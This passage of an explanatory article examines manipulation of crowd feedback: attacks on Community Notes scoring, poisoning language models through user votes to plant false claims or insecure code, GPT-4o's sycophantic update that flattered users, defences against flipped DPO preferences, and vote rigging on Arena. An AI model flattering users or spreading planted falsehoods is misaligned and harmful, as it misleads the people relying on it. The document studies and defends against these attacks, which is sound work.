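### How X scores a note

X records a vote of "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. It then uses matrix factorisation, the method by which many recommenders predict ratings, to model the vote of rater *u* on note *n*:

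$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall level of votes and *i_u* is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, and the note's slant, *f_n*, are single numbers that can be positive or negative. The algorithm learns them from voting patterns alone, but the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. If the viewpoint and the slant have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

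The remaining term, *i_n*, is the note intercept. It represents the approval that the other terms can't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. A note appears in public only if it has a score of at least 0.40, has a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes some further checks.

When X fits the model, it penalises large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints and slants. This is why one-sided support counts for little. Suppose that all of a note's raters have the same viewpoint *f*, and that each votes *r* above their usual level. The model could attribute this approval to the note's score or to its slant. With many votes and the raters' own numbers held fixed, the combination with the smallest penalty gives a score of:

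$$i_n=\frac{r}{1+5f^2}$$

If *f* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.7, the score is 0.17, and the model attributes the rest of the approval to a slant of 0.67. If half of the raters instead have a viewpoint of −0.8 and rate the note just as highly, a slant in either direction would make the predictions worse for one of the groups, so the slant is zero and the score approaches 0.7.

The formula also gives full weight to raters with a viewpoint of zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes this as both a strength and a vulnerability. The model treats new raters as neutral until they have voted often enough to reveal a viewpoint, which keeps its estimates stable but also means that a partisan with a short record can be counted as neutral.

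### Why good notes wait for votes

A note also needs a certain number of votes, because the penalty pulls its score towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note 8.97 imaginary votes worth zero. Take a note with *k* real votes, and let *r̄* be the average of what remains of those votes after subtracting μ, the raters' generosity and the viewpoint term. The score is then:

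$$i_n=\bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

A note needs 18 votes to reach the 0.40 threshold if its average is 0.6, 36 if its average is 0.5, and 72 if its average is 0.45. A note that averages 0.40 or less can't reach the threshold with any number of votes.

This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also holds back many notes that raters like. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the other main requirements. Of these, 33.7% had an average above 0.40 and lacked only enough votes. Many will never get them, because interest in a post fades quickly. Among those old enough to have a complete record, 44% received no more votes from established raters after their first day.

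Under this formula, a mildly supportive vote can disqualify a note. A note with 36 votes and an average of 0.5 scores just over 0.400. If another rater then gives it mild support, worth 0.3, the score falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies. A "Not Helpful" vote worth −0.2 would instead lower the score to 0.387. Many notes spend some time close to the threshold, where a single vote can change whether they qualify.

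### A suspected campaign in the British election

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of political manipulation of the programme. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and often added their own notes saying no correction was necessary, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

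The evidence of coordination is strong, but it is harder to tell how much the group achieved. Indicator found that the tweets lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual, but also that the group sometimes failed and that some of its arguments were correct. Nobody has established who ran the accounts.

Published notes often disappear even when there is no known campaign against them. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later lost their "Helpful" status. Votes rose sharply once a note became visible. Raters who shared the note author's viewpoint gave it more support, while those with the opposite viewpoint increasingly voted against it. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential users were especially likely to disappear. A prime minister's campaign tweets are both political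 and written by an influential user, so estimating the group's effect fairly would require comparing them with other prominent politicians' tweets.

### How many hostile raters it takes to hide notes

Researchers can't tell from real data which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They assigned each note a helpfulness and slant, and each rater a generosity and viewpoint, then generated 1.84 million votes in a pattern that matched the real programme. They ran X's published algorithm on these votes and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

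The algorithm made many mistakes even when all raters were honest. It left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished in a small test in which every rater voted on every note, but 30–40% with a realistic number of votes and no polarisation.

Truong and colleagues then added two kinds of bad rater. One kind, indiscriminate bad raters, voted against any note that deserved publication, without coordinating, and rated all other notes honestly. When they made up about 12% of raters and misbehaved at every opportunity, the system published only unhelpful notes.

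Coordinated bad raters voted only against helpful notes with a particular slant, as partisans might do to protect politicians on their own side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every note they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. Fewer were needed when honest raters were polarised or voted mostly on notes from one side. Depending on how these conditions were combined, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

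X's public data for June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so suppressing a whole category of notes might take roughly 5% of them, or 58,000 people. To hide one note, attackers need only a sufficient share of that note's votes. In the example with 36 votes, five hostile votes worth −0.2 each would reduce the score from 0.40 to 0.34. A note with 100 votes and the same average would fall from 0.46 to 0.43 and stay up. The five accounts in the British case were therefore enough to matter, at least for notes close to the threshold.

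The simulation has several limits. Its bad raters always knew which notes were truly helpful, but real attackers would not. Its honest raters followed the simple model that the algorithm assumes, which represents viewpoint as a single number. The 12% result comes from one run for each combination of settings, while the results for coordinated raters are averages over 100 runs. The exact thresholds could easily differ on X, but the simplicity of the model makes the high error rate among honest raters more worrying, because the algorithm should do well on data that fits its assumptions.

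An operator could detect a coordinated campaign on this scale by watching for a drop in the share of targeted notes that the algorithm publishes. That share fell from around 20% to 1% as the share of bad raters rose above 20%. But the operator would need a reliable way to tell which notes belong to the targeted group. The algorithm's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate, and they became less accurate under attack.

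### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

X scores notes in two rounds, and between them it removes raters with a poor record. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula for a rater's record:

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

Here *t* is the number of eligible votes, *s* is how many of them matched the note's final status, and *h* is how often the rater called a highly abusive note helpful. X excludes raters who score below 0.66 from the second round. To stop people from copying a known result, X counts only votes cast within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status.

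The filter removes raters based on how well they agree with the outcome, which bad raters help determine. In the simulation, it removed most indiscriminate bad raters as long as they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the consensus so much that their votes no longer looked unusual. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even when it caught a good share of the coordinated raters. Turning the filter off made little difference to the results.

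X's rules for eligible votes add another weakness, because a campaign can improve its members' records by blocking good notes. A vote counts towards a rater's record only if the note eventually becomes "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and about 88% of notes never do. Suppose a rater casts 70 honest votes, 60 of which match the outcome, and 30 hostile votes against good notes. If X publishes all 30 of those notes, the record is 60/100 and the filter removes the rater. If the campaign keeps 20 of them from getting a status, those votes don't count, and the record rises to 60/80, or 0.75.

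Judging contributors by their agreement with the majority may also discourage honest dissent. In September 2022, the programme began to base contributors' right to write notes on how often their votes matched the outcome. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

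Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. That is plausible, but Twitter changed owners in October 2022 and opened the programme to users worldwide soon afterwards, so the new rule may not be the only cause. In a fixed group of 1,202 users, the correlation between votes and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This could have happened because users were hiding their real opinions or because they had begun to judge notes more fairly.

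Two groups have proposed ways to measure raters' reliability better. Alimohammadi and colleagues first remove from the votes the effects of each note, each rater's generosity and their shared viewpoint. They then give more weight to raters whose votes vary little after this adjustment, even if those raters often disagree with the majority. This predicted unseen votes better than X's algorithm. Goyal and colleagues object to treating consistency as a sign of quality, because a partisan who always votes the same way is very consistent. They instead estimate how closely each rater's votes follow the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint, and give more influence to raters whose votes follow it closely.

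Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 45 million real votes from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26–40% fewer votes than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on notes with many ratings. When they added simulated coordinated attacks, the targeted notes' scores also moved much less than under the standard model. But the method still estimates quality from votes, so attackers who supply enough of them can distort the standard it applies to everyone, as they did with X's filter.

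### Faking agreement between opponents

Promoting a note is harder than hiding one, because the note needs support from both sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group could fake that support with accounts that the model treats as holding different views. They ran the tests offline on X's public data up to January 2025, so they did not affect any notes on X.

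For each note less than two weeks old, they estimated the smallest number of extra votes that would lift its score above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten. The smaller percentages apply if the false votes came only from the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts covered, and the larger ones apply if the votes came from the full range found among real raters.

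| Notes with a score below | Narrower range of viewpoints | Full range of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the threshold for "Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Fewer than ten votes could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 7.0% under the more cautious assumption. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be promoted with so few votes. The danger is greatest for mediocre notes and those that split opinion, some of which may be misleading.

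Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" vote can occasionally raise a note's score. If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to a graph of votes against viewpoints. The slope is the note's slant, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is its score. A low vote at one end of the graph can tilt the line enough to raise its height at zero, so an operator can't assess an attack just by counting votes for and against a note.

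The estimates assume that only the attackers cast new votes. In practice, a note that becomes visible attracts many more votes, and a poor one may soon lose its status. However, some notes might need even fewer votes than estimated, because the search for the smallest number was approximate.

### What the live system adds

Neither simulation tested everything that X runs. Truong and colleagues included the core model and the filter for unreliable raters, while Selvam and colleagues studied only the core model. *Gaming Consensus* discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and that the lead researcher had been an intern on the team. These researchers know the safeguards better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in presenting them favourably.

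Some of the safeguards that Selvam and colleagues list require broader support for a note, such as at least four "Helpful" votes from raters on each side. X also recalculates the note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does badly in this test needs more votes. Selvam and colleagues concede that the four-vote minimum would make their attack only slightly harder, because the attack already includes votes from both sides.

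X uses correlated-rater detection to find groups whose votes coincide too often. It may then drop their votes or recalculate the scores without them. In May 2025, X extended the method to coordination between note writers and raters. X said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that the system "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Groups that attack many notes are the easiest to detect this way because every joint vote adds evidence, while a group that acts once and then disbands leaves much less.

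The most important new safeguard, which X introduced as a result of the work on fake consensus, compares a note's score with the votes of a sample of raters. Contributors can ordinarily vote on any note, so an attacker can use every account they control to vote on the target. But X also asks selected contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from these solicited votes alone. If this score differs too much from the one based on all votes, X doesn't give the note "Helpful" status.

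Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. Attackers with ten accounts would have a 9.6% chance of X asking at least one of them, and they would need 1,000 accounts to expect ten requests. Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of ten accounts and their votes at about $30, so the sampled check would raise it to around $3,000 per note. Honest contributors could still vote on any note, and their votes would count towards the main score.

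The hundredfold figure comes from a simple cost model, and the 1% rate is illustrative. Selvam and colleagues did not report testing the finished defence against attackers who try to evade it. Attackers could also spread the cost of their accounts over many notes, although that would expose them to correlated-rater detection.

The check also needs enough sampled votes. Laprevotte studied one set of 11,498 notes that X's existing system had not published, and only 635 of them had at least three sampled votes of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X may have sampled fewer votes on these notes because they were unpublished, but the figure suggests that the second score will often be based on very little data.

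Most of these safeguards can only stop X from showing a note. The sampled check, the minimum on each side and the test without the most active raters cannot restore an accurate note that a campaign has voted down. Dropping correlated votes could help against suppression, but X's 2025 statement mentioned only notes that achieve "Helpful" status. A group like the one in the British election may therefore face weaker defences than a group that promotes false notes.

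### Publishing notes by precedent

Laprevotte proposed a rule that makes suppression harder and removes the long wait for votes. It compares the votes on a new note with the votes that earlier notes had when X decided on them. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each side of the political scale:

- the strength of support
- the strength of opposition
- the number of votes
- the number of votes from people far from the centre

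The rule publishes a note if it did at least as well on all eight measures as at least five notes that X had published. The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and no note that X had rated "Not Helpful" may have matched or beaten it on all eight measures. It must still qualify if one imaginary hostile vote of the greatest possible weight is added. Unlike in X's core model, an extra supportive vote can never disqualify a note, as long as the raters' numbers and the list of precedents stay fixed.

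Laprevotte replayed the votes on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Sampled raters found the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's notes.

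A note would appear if either the rule or X's existing system approved it. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 unpublished ones. The table shows the share of notes whose status the attackers could reverse with established accounts.

| Aim | System | 1 account | 5 accounts | 10 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a published note | Core model alone | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
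| Hide a published note | Core model plus precedent rule | 5.6% | 52.5% | 78.7% | 91.8% |
| Promote an unpublished note | Core model alone | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
| Promote an unpublished note | Core model plus precedent rule | 2.7% | 17.7% | 48.0% | 69.3% |

The arrangement makes notes harder to hide, because attackers have to defeat both systems, but easier to promote, because they need to satisfy only one. The added protection against hiding is large against a single account but nearly gone against 20. The added risk of promotion is greatest from groups of about five to ten accounts.

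Laprevotte tested a remedy that requires a note to qualify even without its strongest possible supporting vote. This reduced the share of notes that five accounts could promote from 17.7% to 11.9%, still three times the rate for the core model alone. It also cut the number of additional notes from 35,945 to 19,927 and the median time saved from 0.9 hours to about ten minutes.

The percentages are rough estimates for X. Laprevotte used a reconstruction of the core model that left out several filters and approved 59.7% of the notes X's core model had published. The simulation also didn't include correlated-rater detection or the sampled check. But the results for the core model support the arithmetic of the 36-vote example by suggesting that a few votes can hide many published notes.

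### Robustness against speed, coverage and openness

Almost every defence has the drawback of delaying notes or reducing the number that X shows. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. X publishes only around one in ten notes, and Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours. An attacker who can't block a note permanently may therefore still reduce its effect by delaying it for a day.

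Some precautions do little harm by this standard. In March 2025 X documented a minimum wait of 30 minutes for every note, to let more votes arrive, and a wait of up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. The model's inputs include whether the votes came in bursts. Even the longer wait is short compared with the usual delay. Requiring more votes does more harm, because many notes stop receiving them after the first day.

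Selvam and colleagues reviewed other ways to make attacks harder. Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts harder to obtain but exclude some honest contributors. Tests to block automated voting would slow everyone down. A model with more than one dimension of viewpoint might be harder to manipulate, but it could reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste in humour or writing style. The researchers favour the sampled check because it makes attacks harder without excluding anyone or slowing the voting.

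The number of imaginary hostile votes also affects coverage. Without one, Laprevotte's rule would have added 139,019 notes instead of 35,945, but sampled raters found those notes helpful only 82.7% of the time. With two, it added only 8,588 and was slower than X. One vote is a reasonable compromise on these figures, though an operator more worried about suppression than promotion might choose differently.

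X also publishes its code and, after 48 hours, the votes. Attackers can use these to estimate the values the model assigns to each rater and note. Publishing them has also let outsiders measure how often published notes disappear and find weaknesses in the algorithm, at least one of which X has fixed as a result. Withholding the data would make attacks harder to plan, but X would lose much of this scrutiny, and determined attackers could still learn a lot by watching which notes appear.

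Truong and colleagues could not test the programmes at Meta and TikTok, because neither company gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. Meta has disclosed that it publishes about 6% of proposed notes. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest were poor, how many got too few votes and how many were blocked by a coordinated campaign.

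## Upvotes and downvotes that train language models

Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and developers can use these votes to train later versions of the underlying language model. A false vote could therefore change the answers other people get, whereas a false vote in Community Notes affects whether a note appears.

### How a vote changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and preference tuning raises the probability of answers that people approved and lowers the probability of answers they rejected. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn from people's judgements directly.

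One of these, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up buttons because each training example is a single answer with a single vote. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used it for most of their experiments on hostile feedback. Training minimises the average, over all examples, of:

$$1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z(x)\,]\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\ln p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\ln p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

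Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *f* is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. *p_new* is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, and *p_old* is the probability that a fixed copy from before training gives it. So *r* starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. *z* is the average of *r* over the answers that the model now gives to the prompt, so an upvoted answer counts as an improvement only if its *r* is above that average. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how sharply the result responds to a change in the model.

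If β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and *z* is ignored, every example starts with a loss of 0.5. If an upvoted answer becomes ten times as likely, *r* is 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. For a downvoted answer, the same change raises the loss to 0.56. Training reduces the loss, so it makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely, regardless of whether they are true.

A false spam label also affects messages that nobody reported, but a spam filter can only put them in the wrong category. A language model uses the same parameters to write about every subject, so if training makes it more likely to say that an invented animal exists, it may say so in reply to questions the attacker never asked. A vote is also less precise than a spam label, because it covers the whole answer and reinforces a false sentence along with the correct ones around it. The attacker faces an extra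 restriction because they choose the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer.

### Planting false claims with feedback

Hillel and colleagues, most of them at MIT, worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They tried to plant three kinds of content: claims that invented animals are real, false financial news, and code that disables a security check on internet connections. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated ratings, which they used in place of honest users' votes.

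The researchers first put the poisoned examples directly into the training set, which an attacker could do only with access to the developer's systems. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general scores would have missed the attack.

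Hillel and colleagues regarded this as an upper limit on what feedback could do. In the more realistic setting, the attacker was an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The results were weaker and much less consistent:

| Planted content | Test | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Choice of two statements | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
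| False financial news | Choice of two statements | 34% | 80.7% |
| Invented animals and false news | Open-ended questions | Not applicable | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |

Random guessing between the two statements would score 50%, so a model that scores 51% no longer reliably rejects the falsehood but hasn't clearly adopted it. When the researchers increased the training set to 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, a share of a chatbot's feedback that few attackers could supply, the falsehood appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

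Insecure code was the exception. After training on the standard set, the model included the flaw in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than overturning learned facts. That seems plausible, since code with this security check switched off is common enough to have appeared in a model's earlier training data.

The training method also mattered. The researchers repeated the test on invented animals with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, and call the effects comparable to those under KTO. But 11% is far below 51% or 65%, so there is only weak evidence that ordinary users could poison a model trained with DPO.

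The most worrying result is that diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary ones didn't stop the attack. In the tests with financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. An obscure subject would therefore be the easiest target, as obscure items are in some recommenders. On a popular subject, honest votes about the same claims might cancel out the false ones.

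One person could cast 100 votes, although they would need more accounts if each account's contribution were capped. But the experiments used small open models and simulated the whole process, from the votes to the retraining. A commercial developer may discard most votes, combine the rest with other signals and check the new model before release. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a commercial model this way.

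### A bad update without an attacker

Ordinary votes from users contributed to a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the release and then began restoring the previous version.

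OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with a weighted combination of several reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the signal from votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the votes have a weight of 10%, the frank answer scores 0.76 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If their weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.64, although nobody has cast a dishonest vote.

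OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. But if users upvote flattery, they will do so in the test as well as in training. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

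OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

The episode is good evidence that developers use votes to train a major commercial model, and that these votes can help change its behaviour for everyone. But the bias came from the votes of a very large number of people, so the episode is poor evidence that a small group could do the same. The problem was also visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, whereas developers would find it much harder to notice a single planted falsehood about a subject that few users ask about.

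### How developers filter feedback

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta handled feedback across 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filters conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the selected conversations. Trained annotators then compare answers, and their preferences provide the main reward signal.

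Meta trained models to predict user reactions such as a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, so the team used them only to help choose which answers to include in the training data. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a useful clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

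The twelfth version fit its reward signal too closely. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher 70.7% of the time, but in a live test one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep that rate below 65%.

Nie and colleagues present these steps as ways to improve quality and did not test them against attackers. Removing near-duplicates would probably weaken a repetitive campaign. The 3% limit would do less because it applies to characters, not the people who talk to them.

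Researchers also collect feedback from what users write in their next message. This avoids relying on the few people who press a button, but the messages can be misleading too. *WildReward* (2026) describes a dataset of about 186,000 such examples and points out that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. If developers treated every complaint as a sign of a bad answer, they would teach the model to stop refusing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. Users can give either kind of misleading feedback without intending to poison the model.

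### Training that tolerates false preferences

Developers could also make the training method less sensitive to false votes. Most earlier work on this dealt with random mistakes, but Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents a defence against an attacker who chooses which preferences to reverse.

DPO's loss for one comparison uses the same *r* as KTO:

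$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer that the person preferred and *y_l* is the one they rejected. An attacker reverses the preference by swapping the two. Yang and colleagues studied simple models that score each answer from a fixed list of features. In these models, a swap changes the comparison's gradient, which is its contribution to each training step, by a fixed amount proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. Swapping two very different answers can therefore affect training much more than swapping two nearly identical ones.

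The defender can therefore calculate how much harm each swap could do without knowing which preferences are false. The defence discards the *K* comparisons with the greatest potential for harm. If an attacker has swapped at most *K* of the *N* comparisons, their remaining effect on the average gradient is at most:

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where δ is the largest effect that a swap could have among the comparisons that remain. The defender also pays a price for discarding honest data, and the full guarantee includes both costs. It limits how far the trained model can drift from one trained on clean data, whereas a certificate covers an individual prediction.

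Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, and swapped 30% of them. They measured how far each model's preferences were from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker swapped the most influential comparisons, ordinary DPO scored 0.155 and the defence scored 0.018. This case is the most favourable to the defence, because it discards the same comparisons that the attacker chose.

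Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, the best version of the defence scored 0.118. Ordinary DPO with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model scored 0.130, so discarding data added only a modest benefit. When the attacker swapped fewer preferences, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the defender underestimates *K*, and it hasn't been extended to the large neural networks behind chatbots.

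### False votes on model leaderboards

Votes also help people decide which language model is best. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates the ratings that best explain all the votes. False votes on Arena corrupt the evaluation of models, not their training, but they could still mislead developers and customers. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab used the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

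Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. But models write differently, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that a simple classifier could usually recognise a chosen model with about 95% accuracy. They then ran an offline simulation that added false votes to 1.7 million real ones.

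Moving a model by one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while raising a model from 129th place to 125th took 381. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank.

The attacker has to do far more than vote, because the site picks the two models and most pairs don't include the target. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, or 66 for each vote. This gives the site many chances to notice, and Huang and colleagues use the following formula to compare defences:

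$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number that the site allows per account, and the three *c* terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier that recognises the target. With no protection, one account is enough and the classifier makes up most of the cost, about $440. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts to submit 206,000 prompts. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, and a bot test raises the cost of each action.

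The site can also look for people with unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who copied the public rankings. Publishing slightly altered rankings would expose the copying, but it would also make the leaderboard less accurate.

The Arena team worked with the researchers on these defences, some of which it already had, and said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. New models, like new items in a recommender, are probably still the easiest to promote. Arena also shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve the models. If that data includes votes, false votes could also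 end up in training.

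## Telling an attack from protest or honest disagreement

Suppose a restaurant receives 200 one-star reviews in a day. One person may have posted them all from bought accounts, a union may have asked its members to protest unpaid wages, or 200 wedding guests may have caught food poisoning and complained independently. The restaurant's average falls by the same amount in each case, and a recommender trained on the ratings receives the same numbers.

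In both the dispute over CVE-2023-29218 and the one-star campaigns against news apps, it was hard to tell an attack from protest or honest disagreement. An operator that treats every burst of complaints as an attack will ignore real grievances, but accepting them all as honest opinion lets anyone who can organise a large group get their way.

### Four tests and where they fail

An operator could ask whether the accounts are false, whether the content is false, whether the people coordinated, or whether they intended harm. Each test can go wrong in both directions:

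| Test | Harmful feedback it misses | Useful feedback it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | The Vietnamese mass-reporting network, whose members mainly used authentic accounts | An employee's truthful review of her employer under an invented name |
| False content | A company's campaign to report every trivial rule breach by one rival, all of them real | A true account of food poisoning that gets the date of the meal wrong |
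| Coordination | One man's 50 false reports about his former partner | Reports from neighbours who agreed to warn a platform about a local scam |
| Intent | Hundreds of sincere reports from people who believe a false rumour | A trader's spiteful but correct report that a rival sells counterfeits |

The content test is also hard to apply to ratings and blocks, because nobody can verify a one-star rating the way a moderator can verify that a post contains hate speech. Intent is even harder to determine, because an operator sees clicks but not the reasons for them. In Community Notes, for instance, biased but sincere raters can cast the same votes as a coordinated group.

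The best test depends on what the operator is deciding. For a training label, only accuracy matters, so the spiteful trader's report is a good label and the sincere believers' reports are bad ones. When the operator is deciding whether to punish the people who reported, honesty matters much more, because it would be wrong to suspend someone for an innocent mistake.

Coordination mainly affects how much weight an operator should give to the number of people on each side. Suppose each person who reports or defends a post judges it correctly 60% of the time. If 200 people judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If all 200 follow one organiser, they will be right only 60% of the time, because they are all repeating one judgement. An operator can therefore discount coordinated feedback without accusing anyone of bad faith.

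### Coordinated data as a way to influence a platform

Some researchers regard coordinated changes to data as a legitimate tool for people who depend on a platform but have no say in how it works. They call this algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed its basic theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), using freelancers and other gig workers as their main example.

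In their model, a share α of a platform's users form a group and change their own data according to an agreed rule. Everyone else's data stays the same, so the company trains its classifier on a mixture:

$$\mathcal{P}=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}^{*}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0$$

Here 𝒫₀ is the ordinary data and 𝒫* is the data after the group's change. The main theorem covers a group that wants to plant a signal. For example, freelancers might all use the same unusual formatting in their résumés, so that the classifier learns to associate it with highly qualified people. The group's success, *S*(α), is the chance that a randomly chosen person would get the desired label after adding the signal. If members can change both their data and its labels, then:

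$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi-\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

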